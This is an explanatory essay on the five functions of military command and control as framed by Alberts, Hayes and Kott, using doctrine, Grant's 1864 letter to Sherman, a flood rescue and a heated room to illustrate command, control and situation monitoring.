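# The Five Functions of Command and Control: Command, Control, Sensemaking, Execution and Situation Monitoring

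## What command and control means, and where the five functions come from

Command and control (C2) is the military name for focusing the efforts of many people, organisations and machines on a purpose. A battle, an evacuation or the relief of a flooded region takes more people than one person can direct. Vehicles, aircraft and time run short, and the situation keeps changing, partly because of what the participants do. Somebody has to decide what the effort is for, divide up the work, find out what is happening, choose the next step and see that it gets done. Armies have mostly dealt with this by putting one person in charge, and for a long time studies of command focused largely on those individuals.

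The phrase "command and control" is much newer than the practice. Alberts and Nissen (2009), in *Toward Harmonizing Command and Control with Organization and Management Theory*, trace it to the military writer Henri de Jomini, who used both words in a section title of *The Art of War* in 1838. They find it in regular use only from around the middle of the twentieth century, when President Truman told General MacArthur to "take command and control of the forces". Some writers took command to be what the commander does and control to be how a staff turns the commander's will into instructions, while others called command the art and control the science.

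### The official definition

For the US Defense Department, command and control is the authority and direction that a "properly designated commander" exercises over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022), a briefing for members of Congress, gives this short definition. NIST's *Command and Control*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, preserves a longer version, which covers "assigned and attached" forces and adds a sentence on the personnel, equipment, communications, facilities and procedures that a commander employs. Both versions give the authority to one commander. The Air University's *Command and Control Terms of Reference* points out that American joint doctrine likewise treats command as the authority a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates. The U.S. Air Force's *Command and Control* (2025), a doctrine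 publication, still begins its overview chapter with a section titled "The Commander".

*Understanding Command and Control* (Alberts and Hayes, 2006) argues that this official definition is of little use for research. David Alberts worked on C2 in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and Richard Hayes worked at the research firm Evidence Based Research. Under the definition, an observer can check whether C2 exists by looking for a properly designated commander, but can judge its quality only by whether the mission succeeds. Alberts and Hayes thought this a bad measure because choosing the mission is itself part of command. A commander who sets an impossible objective has failed before the operation begins, and one who sets a very easy objective will succeed without having commanded well. Success also depends on the enemy and the means available, so a force can lose despite excellent C2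 or win despite incompetent C2.

Alberts and Hayes proposed to list the things that C2 has to accomplish and to judge how well an organisation accomplishes them, whoever does the work. In their words, "C2 is not about 'who'; it is about 'what.'" A single commander is then one possible arrangement among many. The work might also fall to a committee, to several organisations that negotiate as equals, or to nobody in particular, if the right pattern emerges from the way people interact. Alberts and Hayes wanted this flexibility because they were interested in joint civil and military operations. As Alberts and Nissen later put it, often no single entity is "in command" of such operations, so a definition that requires a commander would not cover many of them.

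The official wording serves legal purposes better than the functional one does. A court or a parliament needs to know who had the authority to give an order, and a list of functions does not identify that person. NATO's *Exploring New Command and Control Concepts and Capabilities* (2006), the final report of a research group that Alberts chaired, concedes that governments wrote their definitions for legal and institutional ends, and calls them "politically rather than scientifically correct". The functional account treats the "who" as something that can vary. It is part of the C2 approach, which covers who holds the right to make which decisions, who interacts with whom, and who has which information.

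### The process diagram and its origin

The NATO group, SAS-050, brought together researchers from nine member countries, Australia and Sweden. Hayes was also a member. The group's task was to build a model of C2 general enough to compare traditional arrangements with new, networked ones, and it collected more than 300 variables and more than 3,000 relationships among them. It drew a one-page overview to keep the model understandable, which *AF2T2EA* (Phister, 2006) reproduces as "Generic C2 Process". In the overview, a command approach and a control approach shape both the collection and dissemination of information and sensemaking, the process by which individuals and teams arrive at awareness, understanding and decisions. Decisions lead to actions, which have direct effects and further consequences. These change the state of the world, and the collection of information begins again.

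Alberts and Hayes acknowledge that they owe a lot to this three-year collaboration. The group, in turn, took its idea of a space of C2 approaches largely from early drafts of their book. Alberts and Hayes's own process diagram is similar to NATO's but tidier. It has boxes for command, control, sensemaking, execution and "situation information", and each arrow represents the product of one process going into another.

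Situation information covers all the equipment and activity that senses, processes, protects and distributes information. The resulting information, including reports on the effects of earlier actions, goes to every other box. Command produces intent, which consists of the purpose of the undertaking, its priorities and the risks accepted in pursuing it. Control interprets and expresses that intent, as far as command allows, and passes it to sensemaking. The people doing the sensemaking use the intent and the situation information to work out what is going on and decide which actions to take and when. Execution turns those decisions into actions, and their effects are reported in the next round of situation information. Meanwhile, control judges whether the effort is on track. It can adjust roles, rules and resources within the limits command has set, and it refers any larger change that is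 needed back to command.

### The four domains

Alberts and Hayes place all this activity in four domains. The physical domain includes terrain, vehicles, radios and satellites. The information domain is the content of reports and databases, such as the recorded position of a unit. The cognitive domain is what individual people perceive, understand and decide, and the social domain is the relations and interactions between them. A failure in one domain can look like a failure in another. For example, an accurate position report can sit in a database (information) while the officer who needs it misreads the map (cognitive), or while two headquarters that distrust each other decline to share it (social).

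Their own teaching example is a heated room. Command consists of choosing a temperature. Control consists of turning that choice into rules: the temperatures at which the heater goes on and off, and those at which the air conditioner does. A thermometer supplies the situation information. The behaviour of the room then fits in one line,

T(t) = T(t − Δt) + ∂(t − Δt),

where T is the room temperature and ∂ is the gain or loss over the short interval Δt, which depends on the power of the heater or air conditioner, the temperature at the start of the interval, the room and the weather outside. So far only the physical and information domains are involved. Suppose now that the aim is the comfort of the occupants instead of a number on a dial. Comfort differs from person to person, so the cognitive domain comes in. Suppose next that the occupants get their own fans, blinds and switches. One may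 open a window while another turns up the heat, and they have to delegate, bargain or collaborate to settle what the room should be like, which brings in the social domain.

In this scheme, sensemaking begins at the edge of the information domain, when someone perceives a report, and continues through the cognitive and social domains until just before anyone acts. Execution can take place in any of the four domains and have effects in any of them. For example, bombing a bridge has a direct effect in the physical domain and may indirectly affect the enemy's morale. A propaganda broadcast directly affects morale and may have indirect effects in the physical domain.

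### From two functions to five

The current five-part list comes from *How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?* (Kott and Alberts, 2017), a magazine article on organisations that mix people with robots and software agents. Alexander Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, and Alberts had by then moved to the Institute for Defense Analyses. They call command, control, sensemaking, execution and situation monitoring the "essential C2 functions" for creating desired effects in a dynamic context, and cite the 2006 book as their source.

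The book's list, under almost the same heading, has seven entries: setting the intent; deciding who does what and how the participants relate to one another; setting rules and limits; monitoring the situation and judging progress; inspiring people and winning their trust; training and educating them; and supplying resources. Sensemaking and execution are not among them. The functions Kott and Alberts list are the boxes of the process diagram, with one renamed.

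| Function | What it does | Its place in the 2006 book |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Sets intent and creates the conditions for achieving it: roles, relationships, rules, constraints and resources | C2 in the strict sense |
| Control | Judges whether efforts are on track and adjusts them within the limits set by command | C2 in the strict sense |
| Sensemaking | Turns available information into awareness, understanding, prediction and a decision | Separate from C2 in chapter 2, a subset of it in chapter 5 |
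| Execution | Carries out decisions and coordinates the resulting actions in time and space | Outside C2, under conditions that C2 sets |
| Situation monitoring | Collects and passes on information about the environment, one's own side and the effects of action | A box called "situation information" |

Alberts and Hayes are inconsistent about whether sensemaking is part of C2. Early in the book they write that C2 establishes the conditions for sensemaking and is separate from it. In the fifth chapter they sort behaviour into three kinds (performing C2 functions, making sense of the situation, and responding to it), count the first two as C2, and call sensemaking a subset of C2. The most likely reason for the inconsistency is that commanders also have to make sense of things, both when they decide how a headquarters should be organised and when they decide what it should do that afternoon.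 Alberts and Hayes wanted to keep the thinking about organisation inside command, and they remark that the label hardly matters so long as the model includes the activity.

Monitoring also appears twice in the 2006 work, once as one of the seven listed jobs and once, in effect, as the sensors and networks behind the information box. The newer name, "situation monitoring", seems to combine the two. Kott and Alberts do not discuss the change, and they cover monitoring in less depth than the 2006 work does. Situation monitoring is the only one of the five functions without its own section in their article.

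The change in the list affects how blame is assigned. Suppose a convoy has clear orders and a good map but takes a wrong turning. Under the strict 2006 usage, execution failed and C2 may have been faultless. Under the 2017 usage, C2 failed, because execution is one of its functions. The strict usage is better for isolating what a headquarters contributed. The wider usage is more convenient for deciding which jobs to give to people and which to machines, the question Kott and Alberts were addressing, because a machine might take on any of the five functions. The book gave them some support for the wider usage, since it describes all three kinds of behaviour as functions of an enterprise, though not as functions of C2.

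### What kind of claim the framework makes

The five functions belong to a conceptual model, a set of concepts and relations between them that must be filled in with variables and rules before anyone can calculate or predict with it. The diagram of the heated room has boxes for command, control, heating, cooling, a sensor, the room and its surroundings. These boxes stay the same when comfort replaces temperature or the occupants take over the switches, and only the variables and rules inside them change. Alberts and Hayes likewise treat a model of a traditional headquarters, in which one commander chooses among options that a staff has prepared, as one way of filling in their general diagram. That diagram prescribes no order of work or chain of command, so it is neither a procedure nor a doctrine.

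This limits what "essential" can mean. Alberts and Hayes judge a conceptual model by whether its concepts are necessary and sufficient for its intended purpose. Their purpose was to compare approaches to C2, and in particular to explore the networked ones they favoured. Calling the functions essential for that purpose is a weaker claim than Kott and Alberts's figure caption, which states that an organisation "must execute" all five to create the effects it wants in a complex, dynamic environment.

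The early evidence concerns only how much the NATO model covers. Phister, an Air Force researcher and member of SAS-050, mapped the 233 variables then in the model onto the seven steps by which the US Air Force finds and attacks a target, from "anticipate" to "assess". He found no major gaps. This suggests that the variables were sufficient to describe one well-understood military process, but it could not show that organisations performing the functions well do better than others. As a member of the group, Phister was also hardly an independent judge. NATO's report says that such a model is never "finished", and a later research group's work led to NATO's *C2 Conceptual Reference Model Version 2.0* (2009).

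The functional view also left the meaning of the term unsettled. *Generating a Conceptual Framework on Command and Control* (2020), from NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence (C2COE), still found that the concept "needs clarification". The UK government's *Anatomy of Command and Control* describes a concept with "vague boundaries", and notes that Alberts and Hayes offered a set of attributes as "trail markers" instead of an absolute definition.

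Alberts and Hayes also meant the functions to apply outside the armed forces. They repeatedly write "command and control (or management)", and state that the functions hold for civilian and industrial enterprises and at every level of an organisation, from the whole enterprise down to a single task. Alberts and Nissen argue that much of what commanders do is organising and managing, and that students of C2 had neglected what management scholars already knew, that no single way of organising is best. Kott and Alberts begin their article with homes and workplaces, then turn to warfare as "a particularly challenging domain" of the same problem.

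## Command: setting the purpose and the conditions for achieving it

Command sets intent and creates the conditions for achieving it. An early example is a letter that Ulysses S. Grant, who led the Union armies in the American Civil War, wrote to William T. Sherman in April 1864. Sherman was to attack Joseph Johnston's Confederate army, break it up, push as far as he could into enemy country and damage the resources there that supported the war. Other Union forces would move at the same time. Grant left Sherman to plan the campaign and "free to execute it" in his own way, but wanted to see the plan as early as possible. He thus set a purpose, gave Sherman a role and settled how much they would have to consult. The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019), a doctrine manual on delegating decisions, reprints part of the letter as a model.

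### The parts of command

In *Planning: Complex Endeavors*, published in 2007 by the Pentagon's Command and Control Research Program (CCRP), Alberts and Hayes describe the work of command as a set of questions. What should the participants accomplish, and within what limits and priorities? Who is responsible for what? How should resources and information be distributed? Which interactions should command allow, require or prohibit?

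Command starts with intent. Alberts and Hayes date the start of an operation from the moment someone forms an intent, even if nobody has put it into words. This may be well before anyone acts. The intent need not contain a solution at that stage, and may be no more than recognising a problem that somebody has to deal with. In fast-changing situations, the time taken to put the other conditions in place has often been critical to success.

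Those conditions begin with roles, responsibilities and relationships. Giving an organisation a role makes it part of the team instead of part of the surroundings. Relationships include who passes information to whom. In armies, information used to follow the chain of command, but on a network it can take other routes, so command must include deciding those routes separately. Alberts and Hayes would judge the resulting arrangement by whether somebody holds every necessary role, whether the necessary relationships exist, and whether people know what others expect of them.

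Rules and constraints limit what participants may do. Some are more or less fixed, such as the customs of a profession. Command sets others for a particular situation, such as rules of engagement, which govern when a force may use its weapons. Finally, command allocates resources, which Alberts and Hayes take to include information as well as people and materiel.

Kott and Alberts differ slightly from the 2006 division in that they include rules and constraints in intent and do not mention resources under command. Once an operation is under way, control can adjust rules but not intent, so if rules were part of intent, control would have to refer every new rule to command. The 2006 division seems more workable because it separates a purpose from the restrictions on pursuing it.

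### Why intent has to cover risk

Alberts and Hayes think a statement of intent means little unless it specifies how much risk is acceptable. The Defense Department definition they were working with covered an operation's purpose and desired end state but made risk optional, adding that the intent "may also include" how much was acceptable.

Suppose a rescue team has orders to bring everyone off a flooded island by nightfall, and the wind picks up. One pilot keeps flying because the purpose is to get everyone off, while another turns back because losing a helicopter would end the rescue. Nobody has told them how much to risk for the rescue, so they disagree about it, and both can claim to be following the intent.

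Alberts and Hayes allow an intent to leave risk unstated only if the situation is normal and training, education and doctrine have already taught everyone which risks to run. Grant's letter may be an example. The passage that the US Army reprints sets no limit on the losses Sherman could take, and Grant presumably trusted him to judge that himself.

The later joint definition, which the Army quotes, omits risk. The Army covers risk in a separate principle, which has commanders analyse the risks with their subordinates and weigh the danger to the force and the mission against the expected benefit. Keeping risk separate helps keep the intent short, and the Army wants it no longer than a brief paragraph so that soldiers two levels down can remember it. But the Army also expects subordinates to fall back on the intent when the plan has failed and they cannot reach their commander, which is when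 they most need to know how much they are allowed to lose. It probably matters little which paragraph of an order contains the limit on risk, as long as the people acting on the order know it.

### Commander's intent, command intent and intent

The usual military term for the purpose is "commander's intent", which ties it to a person. The British field marshal William Slim recalled that other people wrote his operation orders throughout the Second World War, except for the paragraph headed "intention", which he wrote himself. The US Army still tells commanders to prepare their intent personally.

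Alberts and Hayes object that the term "commander's intent" assumes both a commander and a formal planning process before the action. They consider "command intent" better because it can describe a collective purpose. It requires the participants to work toward the same goal (unity of purpose) but does not require one person to be in charge (unity of command). They prefer plain "intent" to both because it assumes nothing about where the purpose came from, so a researcher can ask what the intent does and how well the participants have established it.

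Network-centric warfare is the idea that forces with a shared picture of events can largely coordinate themselves. Early writing on it used the term "commander's intent", which Alberts and Hayes also thought had narrowed people's view of what was possible. Their preferred term did not catch on, and they themselves still wrote "command intent" in the CCRP book a year later.

### Coalitions with nobody in charge

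The choice of word matters most where there is no supreme authority. Alberts and Hayes use the term "complex endeavors" for undertakings such as rebuilding a country after a war, which may involve several armies, government departments, aid agencies and companies. These participants can have separate chains of command and different views of the situation. Their aims may conflict, or they may share aims but rank them differently. Each takes part because it benefits from doing so.

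NATO's *AJP-3*, the alliance's doctrine for conducting operations, describes a commander who creates an intent, but adds that where other organisations own many of the assets, the commander may have to negotiate the intent with them instead of directing it. NATO also provides for a "coordinating authority", who can require the parties to consult but cannot compel them to agree. If discussion fails, the coordinator refers the matter to the appropriate authority. That works inside an alliance with a political council at the top, but an army and an independent charity may have no common authority to refer it to.

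In Alberts and Hayes's view, intent need not even be negotiated. The participants only have to behave as if they were working toward some common purpose. The intent may never have been explicitly communicated, formally accepted or widely shared.

The parties in such a coalition are fairly clearly still performing command when they negotiate. They settle a purpose, divide up the work and agree limits, which meets the definition, and they leave evidence of having done so. An observer could ask each organisation separately to state the purpose, the priorities and the acceptable risks, and then compare the answers. The observer could also look for tasks that nobody has taken on, and for resources that one organisation has released to another.

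An intent that only emerges is harder to establish. Suppose two charities deliver food to different villages. They may be dividing the work, or each may be using the roads it knows, and the deliveries look the same either way. How they respond to a change in circumstances would be better evidence. If a bridge collapses and one charity takes over the other's villages despite the extra burden, a common purpose is a good explanation. If the villages go hungry while both carry on as before, the earlier coordination was probably a coincidence. Without evidence of this kind, the "as if" test is too generous, since any set of activities that happen to fit together would count as command.

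A common purpose is also hard to produce. Alberts and Hayes list ways to "develop or negotiate common goals and intentions" among the core issues that need more research. They also describe the paradox that planning may benefit most from collaboration when collaboration is hardest, because the participants have not worked together before and lack a common language.

### The longer list and the place of leadership

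Many officers would say that an account of command consisting of purposes, roles, rules and resources leaves out leadership, a complaint Alberts and Hayes expected. Their first list of functions in 2006 had four entries, and they added two more to cover how the commander inspires people and looks after them. A seventh, provisioning, covers resources.

| Function in the 2006 list | What it covers | How the model treats it during an operation |
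|---|---|---|
| Establishing intent | The purpose, its priorities and the accepted risk | Command can change it |
| Determining roles, responsibilities and relationships | Who does what, and who deals with whom | Adjustable |
| Establishing rules and constraints | Schedules, rules of engagement and other limits | Adjustable |
| Monitoring and assessing the situation and progress | Noticing when something has to change | Continues throughout |
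| Inspiring, motivating and engendering trust | Willingness to contribute and to depend on others | Starting condition |
| Training and education | Skills, and a broader grasp of the subject | Starting condition |
| Provisioning | Allocating resources and finding more | The total is a starting condition; the allocation is adjustable |

The three additions became starting conditions because Alberts and Hayes were modelling current operations, and a force can do little to change these things at short notice. A commander can move trucks from one unit to another during a battle, but the number of trucks depends on investments made years before. Training is similar. The CCRP book describes an American cavalry regiment sent to reduce the insurgency around the Iraqi town of Tall Afar. Before the regiment left for Iraq, its commander had the troops trained to deal with Iraqis without insulting them,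 so that training was a starting condition for the operation. Trust may rise or fall during an operation, but in the model the change results from how events interact with the starting conditions, not from command.

This puts the leadership functions on the list and then largely out of sight. In the CCRP book Alberts and Hayes went back to four functions and set leadership aside as not central to planning, though they did not deny its importance. Others regard it as part of what command is. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (2024), a paper sponsored by the Army Research Laboratory, lists leadership among the key components of command, beside authority, responsibility and decision-making. NATO locates the essence of command in "creativity and will" and ties it to a human commander, who has legal authority but must also earn authority through credibility and competence. (Whether only a human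 can hold command is a separate dispute.)

Alberts and Hayes reply that command and leadership do not always come together in one person. Several people may inspire the others, or trust may grow among colleagues without anyone setting out to create it, and a theory should allow for all of these cases. This is a good answer to the claim that leadership must belong to the commander, but a weaker defence of treating trust as a starting condition. According to the US Army, subordinates become more willing to use their initiative as they see their commander support sound decisions, which a commander can do during an operation. Holding trust constant is reasonable when comparing two ways of organising the same force, but it would be a poor way to find out why one commander gets more out of that force than another.

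### Judging command without the result

Mission success is a poor measure of C2, because command chooses the mission and the result depends on much besides command. In the heated room, if the heater is too weak for the winter, everyone stays cold even if they set the dial sensibly. Alberts and Hayes complain that analysts still judge C2 by results, a mistake they say has reached "epidemic proportions".

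They apply the same reasoning to single decisions, judging a decision by whether it was the best one given the information available, not by whether it turned out to be right. They therefore leave "correctness" off their list of the qualities of a good decision.

For intent, they propose four measures:

- whether an intent exists;
- how well it is expressed;
- how far the participants understand and share it;
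- where there are levels of command, whether it fits the intent of the level above.

Sherman's reply to Grant is the sort of evidence needed for these measures. Within a week, Sherman restated the task in his own words and sent a plan. He added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or against Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. A subordinate who can work out what a purpose implies for other people's operations has probably understood it, and Grant could see this before the campaign began.

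A headquarters could score well on all four measures and still keep losing. An order to do something impossible would get full marks if it was clear, everyone understood it, and it fit the wishes of the level above. Yet Alberts and Hayes insist that undertaking an infeasible mission is a failure of command. They accept that people may debate whether a purpose is appropriate, but they deliberately leave that question out of their assessment of intent.

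Research on headquarters has a similar limitation. The CCRP book cites studies of US Army headquarters in Cold War exercises, which found that plans were better when more people and a greater variety of staff sections helped make them. This finding does not show whether the units with better plans also fought better.

Alberts and Hayes write that mission outcomes should be "a factor in the equation", but they object to relying on outcomes alone. To judge whether a set of rules was appropriate, they suggest comparing how well two organisations with similar resources and different rules achieve their purposes. This still judges by results, but more fairly. Repetition would also help. One defeat shows little, but over many similar exercises good and bad luck should roughly even out, so a headquarters' repeated failures are harder to excuse. Real wars seldom provide enough similar cases.

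The gap over impossible missions is easier to close, because the standard Alberts and Hayes use for decisions would also work for purposes. A purpose would meet that standard if command could reasonably expect to achieve it, at a risk it was willing to accept, given what it knew at the time about its means, its opponent and the time available. A commander could meet the standard and still lose, while one who ordered the impossible would fail it even if the enemy happened to surrender.

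## Control and situation monitoring: noticing change and correcting course

When those in command set a purpose and divide up the work, they also guess what will happen. Suppose the rescue team on the flooded island must evacuate 240 people between noon and nightfall at six, and plans to move 40 an hour. By two o'clock it has moved 40 people instead of 80. At that rate, 120 people will still be on the island at nightfall. The boats are queuing for the only jetty, although some could land on a beach.

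Situation monitoring produces the count of people and the news about the jetty. Control consists of comparing the count with the plan, concluding that the effort is off track and reassigning some of the boats to the beach.

### From noticing to adjusting

Alberts and Hayes describe control as a sequence that begins when somebody recognises an "occasion for a decision", meaning that something is not going as expected or planned. The phrase comes from law, where it means that a situation has arisen in which a court can, or must, rule on a point. Good news can also create an occasion. If the water drops and a road reopens, the team could release a helicopter for work elsewhere, but only if somebody notices. Control covers planned efforts as well as current ones, so a forecast at two o'clock that the boats will run out of fuel at four is already an occasion for a decision.

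Control then makes the adjustment if command has delegated enough authority and means to do so. Otherwise, it tells command what decision is needed. Control aims to keep particular features of the situation within bounds set by command, so it depends on command for its standard. For example, getting forty people off in two hours is slow only because command wants all 240 off by six.

Control consists largely of making decisions, so Alberts and Hayes judge it as they judge any decision, by qualities such as whether it comes in time and fits the intent. They would also ask how quickly anyone noticed the change. A team that finds the perfect remedy for the jetty at five o'clock has still performed control badly, because the remedy comes too late.

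Control also has an older, different military meaning. The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 6*, a 1996 manual on command and control, quotes the joint definition of control as "physical or psychological pressures" that make sure people respond as directed. Controlling the boats in that sense means making sure they go to the jetty as ordered, whereas the functional sense includes asking whether the jetty is still the right place to send them. The joint definition of command in the same manual includes controlling forces, so there is no boundary between command and control under these definitions.

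In 2017, Kott and Alberts defined control more widely, as adjusting actions as the situation changes and progress falters. In the 2006 scheme, choosing an action is part of sensemaking, while control changes the conditions under which people choose. Under that scheme, a pilot who decides to fly round a storm is engaged in sensemaking, and a coordinator who reassigns the pilot's passengers to a boat crew is exercising control. Under the 2017 definition, both are exercising control. This is closer to everyday usage, but it leaves few decisions that belong only to sensemaking once an operation has begun.

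### Where control stops and command begins

Alberts and Hayes describe the boundary between command and control in two ways that seem to conflict. In their overview of the model, every change during an operation belongs to control, except a change of intent, which belongs to command. In a later chapter, they write that control determines "whether any adjustments are required" to intent, its expression, or the roles, relationships, rules and constraints in effect.

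The conflict disappears because finding that a change is needed is different from making it. The later passage leaves intent out of what control may change itself. Control may discover at three o'clock that nobody can get all 240 people off by six. It can report this and recommend leaving the healthy adults until morning, but only command can decide that the purpose is now to bring off the children and the sick. Control can restate the intent as far as command allows, for example by turning "everyone off by nightfall" into "the last boat leaves at half past five", because the purpose stays the same.

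Control can therefore never change intent, and it can change other things only as far as command has delegated them. The coordinator may be free to move boats but not to hire more. The US Army made a similar distinction in its 1905 field regulations, under which an order should contain everything beyond the subordinate's independent authority, "but nothing more".

Risk makes the boundary between control and command harder to draw, because the accepted risk is part of intent while rules are not. Suppose a rule grounds the helicopters when the wind exceeds 40 knots, and the coordinator wants to raise the limit to 50. If a sturdier helicopter has arrived and the danger would be no greater, control can change the rule. If the reason is that time is running out, the team would be accepting more danger for the same purpose, so command has to decide. The new rule would read the same in both cases,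 so its wording does not show which function made the change.

Alberts and Hayes point out that in an ambush, when there is no time to ask, junior commanders in most modern forces depart from the plan at once and inform headquarters afterwards. This need not change the intent, since a plan is only a means of achieving it. But if their reaction goes beyond the existing guidance, they have in practice made a decision that belonged to somebody else. Armies expected this under *Auftragstaktik*, the German practice of giving officers a goal and leaving the method to them. According to the US Army, it required leaders to adapt to what they saw, within the commander's intent, even if they violated earlier directives. The intent was then almost the only limit on what they could do.

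People of any rank can perform command or control. A general who moves a battalion from a quiet sector to a threatened one, for the same purpose as before, is performing control. If a few sergeants lose contact with their headquarters and agree to protect a village instead of pressing on to the river, they are performing command.

### The heated room in numbers

The heated room in the 2006 book can illustrate the split between command and control with numbers. Suppose command sets a target of 20 °C, and control turns the heater on at 19 and off at 21. Suppose also that the room loses 0.05 °C a minute with the heater off and gains 0.1 °C a minute with it on. (A real room would lose heat faster the warmer it was.) In the book's equation, the change ∂ over one minute is then −0.05 or +0.1. The room takes 40 minutes to cool from 21 to 19 and 20 minutes to warm up again, so the heater runs for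 a third of each hour and the temperature averages 20 °C.

The target of 20 degrees is the intent. Choosing to switch the heater on at 19 and off at 21 is part of control, and the target does not determine those thresholds. Switching at 19.9 and 20.1 would serve the same intent and keep the room temperature steadier, but the heater would start ten times an hour instead of once.

Alberts and Hayes remark that a thermostat contains elements of both control and sensemaking as they later define them. They do not explain why, but their definitions suggest a reason. In the example, they use "control" in its ordinary sense of acting to get a desired result, so switching on the heater at 19 degrees counts as control. In their narrower sense, control sets the rule, and sensemaking turns a particular reading into a decision to act. The thermostat contains the rule and also applies it. In a headquarters,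 the rule might be a standing instruction, and a duty officer might apply it.

Alberts and Hayes locate sensemaking in people's minds and in their relations with each other, so strictly speaking a thermostat does no sensemaking. It may be more accurate to say that whoever set it did the thinking in advance. Alberts and Hayes describe military doctrine similarly, as "pre-real-time thinking" about situations an organisation expects to meet.

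Such thinking can fail when the situation is unexpected. On a very cold night, the room might lose 0.2 °C a minute. The heater adds only 0.15 °C a minute, so the room still cools by 0.05 °C a minute. Twenty minutes after the heater comes on at 19 °C, the temperature is 18 °C and still falling. The thermostat has followed its rule, but someone has to notice that the rule no longer achieves the intent. A caretaker who notices can fetch a spare heater from next door if the owner has allowed this, but may have to ask before buying one. Only the owner can decide to settle for 17 °C, because that would change the intent.

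Suppose the owner asks for the occupants to be comfortable but names no temperature. The thermometer reads 20 °C, and seven of the ten people in the room are cold. This was acceptable under the old intent, but it now calls for a decision, and the caretaker can raise the switching temperatures to 21 and 23 °C. Aiming for 22 °C used to require the owner's consent, but it is now within control because the purpose is still comfort. The more broadly those exercising command state the purpose, the more those exercising control can adjust without asking.

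Monitoring has to change as well, since there is no generally accepted comfort meter. Alberts and Hayes suggest measuring several physical factors that affect comfort, watching the occupants for sweating or chattering teeth, or having them report how they feel. The caretaker must then interpret the results, taking over part of the sensemaking from the thermostat, while command and control stay where they were. If the occupants get their own switches, fans and blinds, they can take over all five functions.

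| Function | Aim of 20 °C | Aim of comfort, with a caretaker | Aim of comfort, with occupants in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | The owner chooses 20 °C | The owner chooses comfort | The occupants settle what the room should be like |
| Control | The caretaker sets the switching temperatures | The caretaker changes them when people are uncomfortable | The occupants agree who may adjust what, and revise this |
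| Situation monitoring | The thermometer | Instruments, observation or occupants' reports | The occupants' own senses and what they tell each other |
| Sensemaking | The thermostat applies a fixed rule | The caretaker interprets the reports; the thermostat applies the rule | Each occupant, alone or with others |
| Execution | The heater | The heater and any other equipment | The occupants and the equipment they operate |

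Command may pass only partly to the occupants. If the owner still pays for the heating and forbids open windows in winter, the owner keeps part of command and the occupants decide within those limits.

### What monitoring supplies

Situation monitoring stops where a person takes the information in, because that is the beginning of awareness, which belongs to sensemaking.

Suppose a gauge upstream of the island sends the height of the river to a screen in the rescue headquarters. The reading passes the danger mark at three o'clock, but nobody looks at the screen until four. Monitoring has worked, but the headquarters has been unaware of the danger for an hour. If the gauge had jammed instead, an officer who watched the screen all afternoon would have been confident but wrong about the river's height. A new gauge would fix the second problem but not the first, which arose because nobody was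 watching the screen.

According to Alberts and Hayes, researchers introduced the term "awareness" to draw a "bright line" between the information on a display and what a person perceives about the situation. Analysts had traditionally used the quality of information as a proxy for the quality of awareness. This assumes that people in a headquarters know whatever is on their screens, and it makes better sensors look like the answer to problems that sensors cannot solve.

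Information still has to be good before anyone can make use of it. The qualities that matter most for monitoring are:

- correctness, the extent to which it agrees with the facts;
- completeness, the percentage of the relevant information that people have obtained;
- currency, its age;
- precision, its level of detail;
- reach, how widely people can get at it and how much of it they have in common;
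- security, which covers privacy, integrity, authenticity, availability and non-repudiation (a sender cannot later deny having sent a message).

The heated room shows what happens when some of these are missing. If the thermometer reads one degree too high, the thermostat keeps the room between 18 and 20 degrees while the display shows 19 to 21. If the readings are ten minutes old, the temperature swings between 18.5 and 22. If the thermometer reads only to the nearest ten degrees, it shows 20 at both 19 and 21, so the thermostat cannot use it.

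Improving one quality of information can reduce another. Alberts and Hayes compare a meat thermometer that instantly and correctly shows "medium" with one that gives the temperature to within a degree, but with a 30-second delay. Which is more useful depends on how fast the meat is heating and how experienced the cook is. They therefore distinguish currency from timeliness, which is whether information arrives when someone needs it. They also distinguish precision from "accuracy", which they define as precision relative to need, although most people use that word to mean correctness.

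Completeness is the hardest quality to measure because it is a percentage of all the relevant information, and in an unfamiliar situation nobody can list in advance everything that will turn out to be relevant. Alberts and Hayes criticise designers who build systems around fixed lists of who will need which information, and they recommend measuring relevance and completeness afterwards. Measuring afterwards is useful for a review of the rescue, but it does not help an officer who wonders at three o'clock what is missing.

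Measuring reach takes more than one number. Suppose one headquarters can open eight of ten relevant reports and another can open six. On average they have access to 70 per cent of the reports, but they may have as few as four or as many as six in common. Alberts and Hayes therefore measure access and sharing separately. Reach can also conflict with security, because restricting who may read and alter reports can make them more trustworthy while leaving people without access with less complete information.

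### Whether monitoring is a separate function

The works behind the five functions are inconsistent about where monitoring belongs. Alberts and Hayes list "monitoring and assessing the situation and progress" under command and draw situation information as a separate box, but they also tie monitoring to control. Control starts with recognising an occasion for a decision, which they describe as in effect the same command function, traditionally delegated once the other arrangements are in place. Kott and Alberts count monitoring as a separate function but treat "obtaining relevant data" as part of sensemaking. This includes selecting relevant data, resolving conflicts and rejecting false information.

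The best reason for keeping monitoring separate from control is that it can start before there is anything to control. Control means comparing events with an intent, but somebody has to notice a flood before anyone can form the intent to rescue people from it. Monitoring also serves every other function. It provides the information people need to choose a feasible purpose (command), choose actions (sensemaking) and steer a rescue boat (execution). An organisation can also assign monitoring to people who make no decisions about the operation, such as weather station staff.

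Older models of command similarly separate observing a situation from understanding it. In the Headquarters Effectiveness Assessment Tool, a model of traditional headquarters that Alberts and Hayes describe, a headquarters first monitors its surroundings through reports, intelligence and weather data, and then forms an understanding of them. In *Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of the U.S. Marine Corps' 1996 manual, people likewise observe the situation before they orient to it, or work out what it means for them.

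One argument for merging monitoring with control is that control cannot work without feedback. A coordinator who never learns what the boats are doing can issue orders but cannot correct them. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Tactics* describes control in a decentralised force as "feedback about the effects of the action taken", which allows the commander to adapt. The Marines' 1996 manual refers readers to Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* for the idea of feedback as control. Monitoring also depends on the other functions for direction. People place a gauge in a river because a decision may depend on the water level. In small groups the separation can seem artificial, as when an occupant feels cold and shuts a window without reading a display or sending a report.

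Kott and Alberts write that control involves all the other elements of the process, performed repeatedly. This is a poor reason for merging monitoring in particular into control, because the same reasoning would also merge sensemaking and execution into it.

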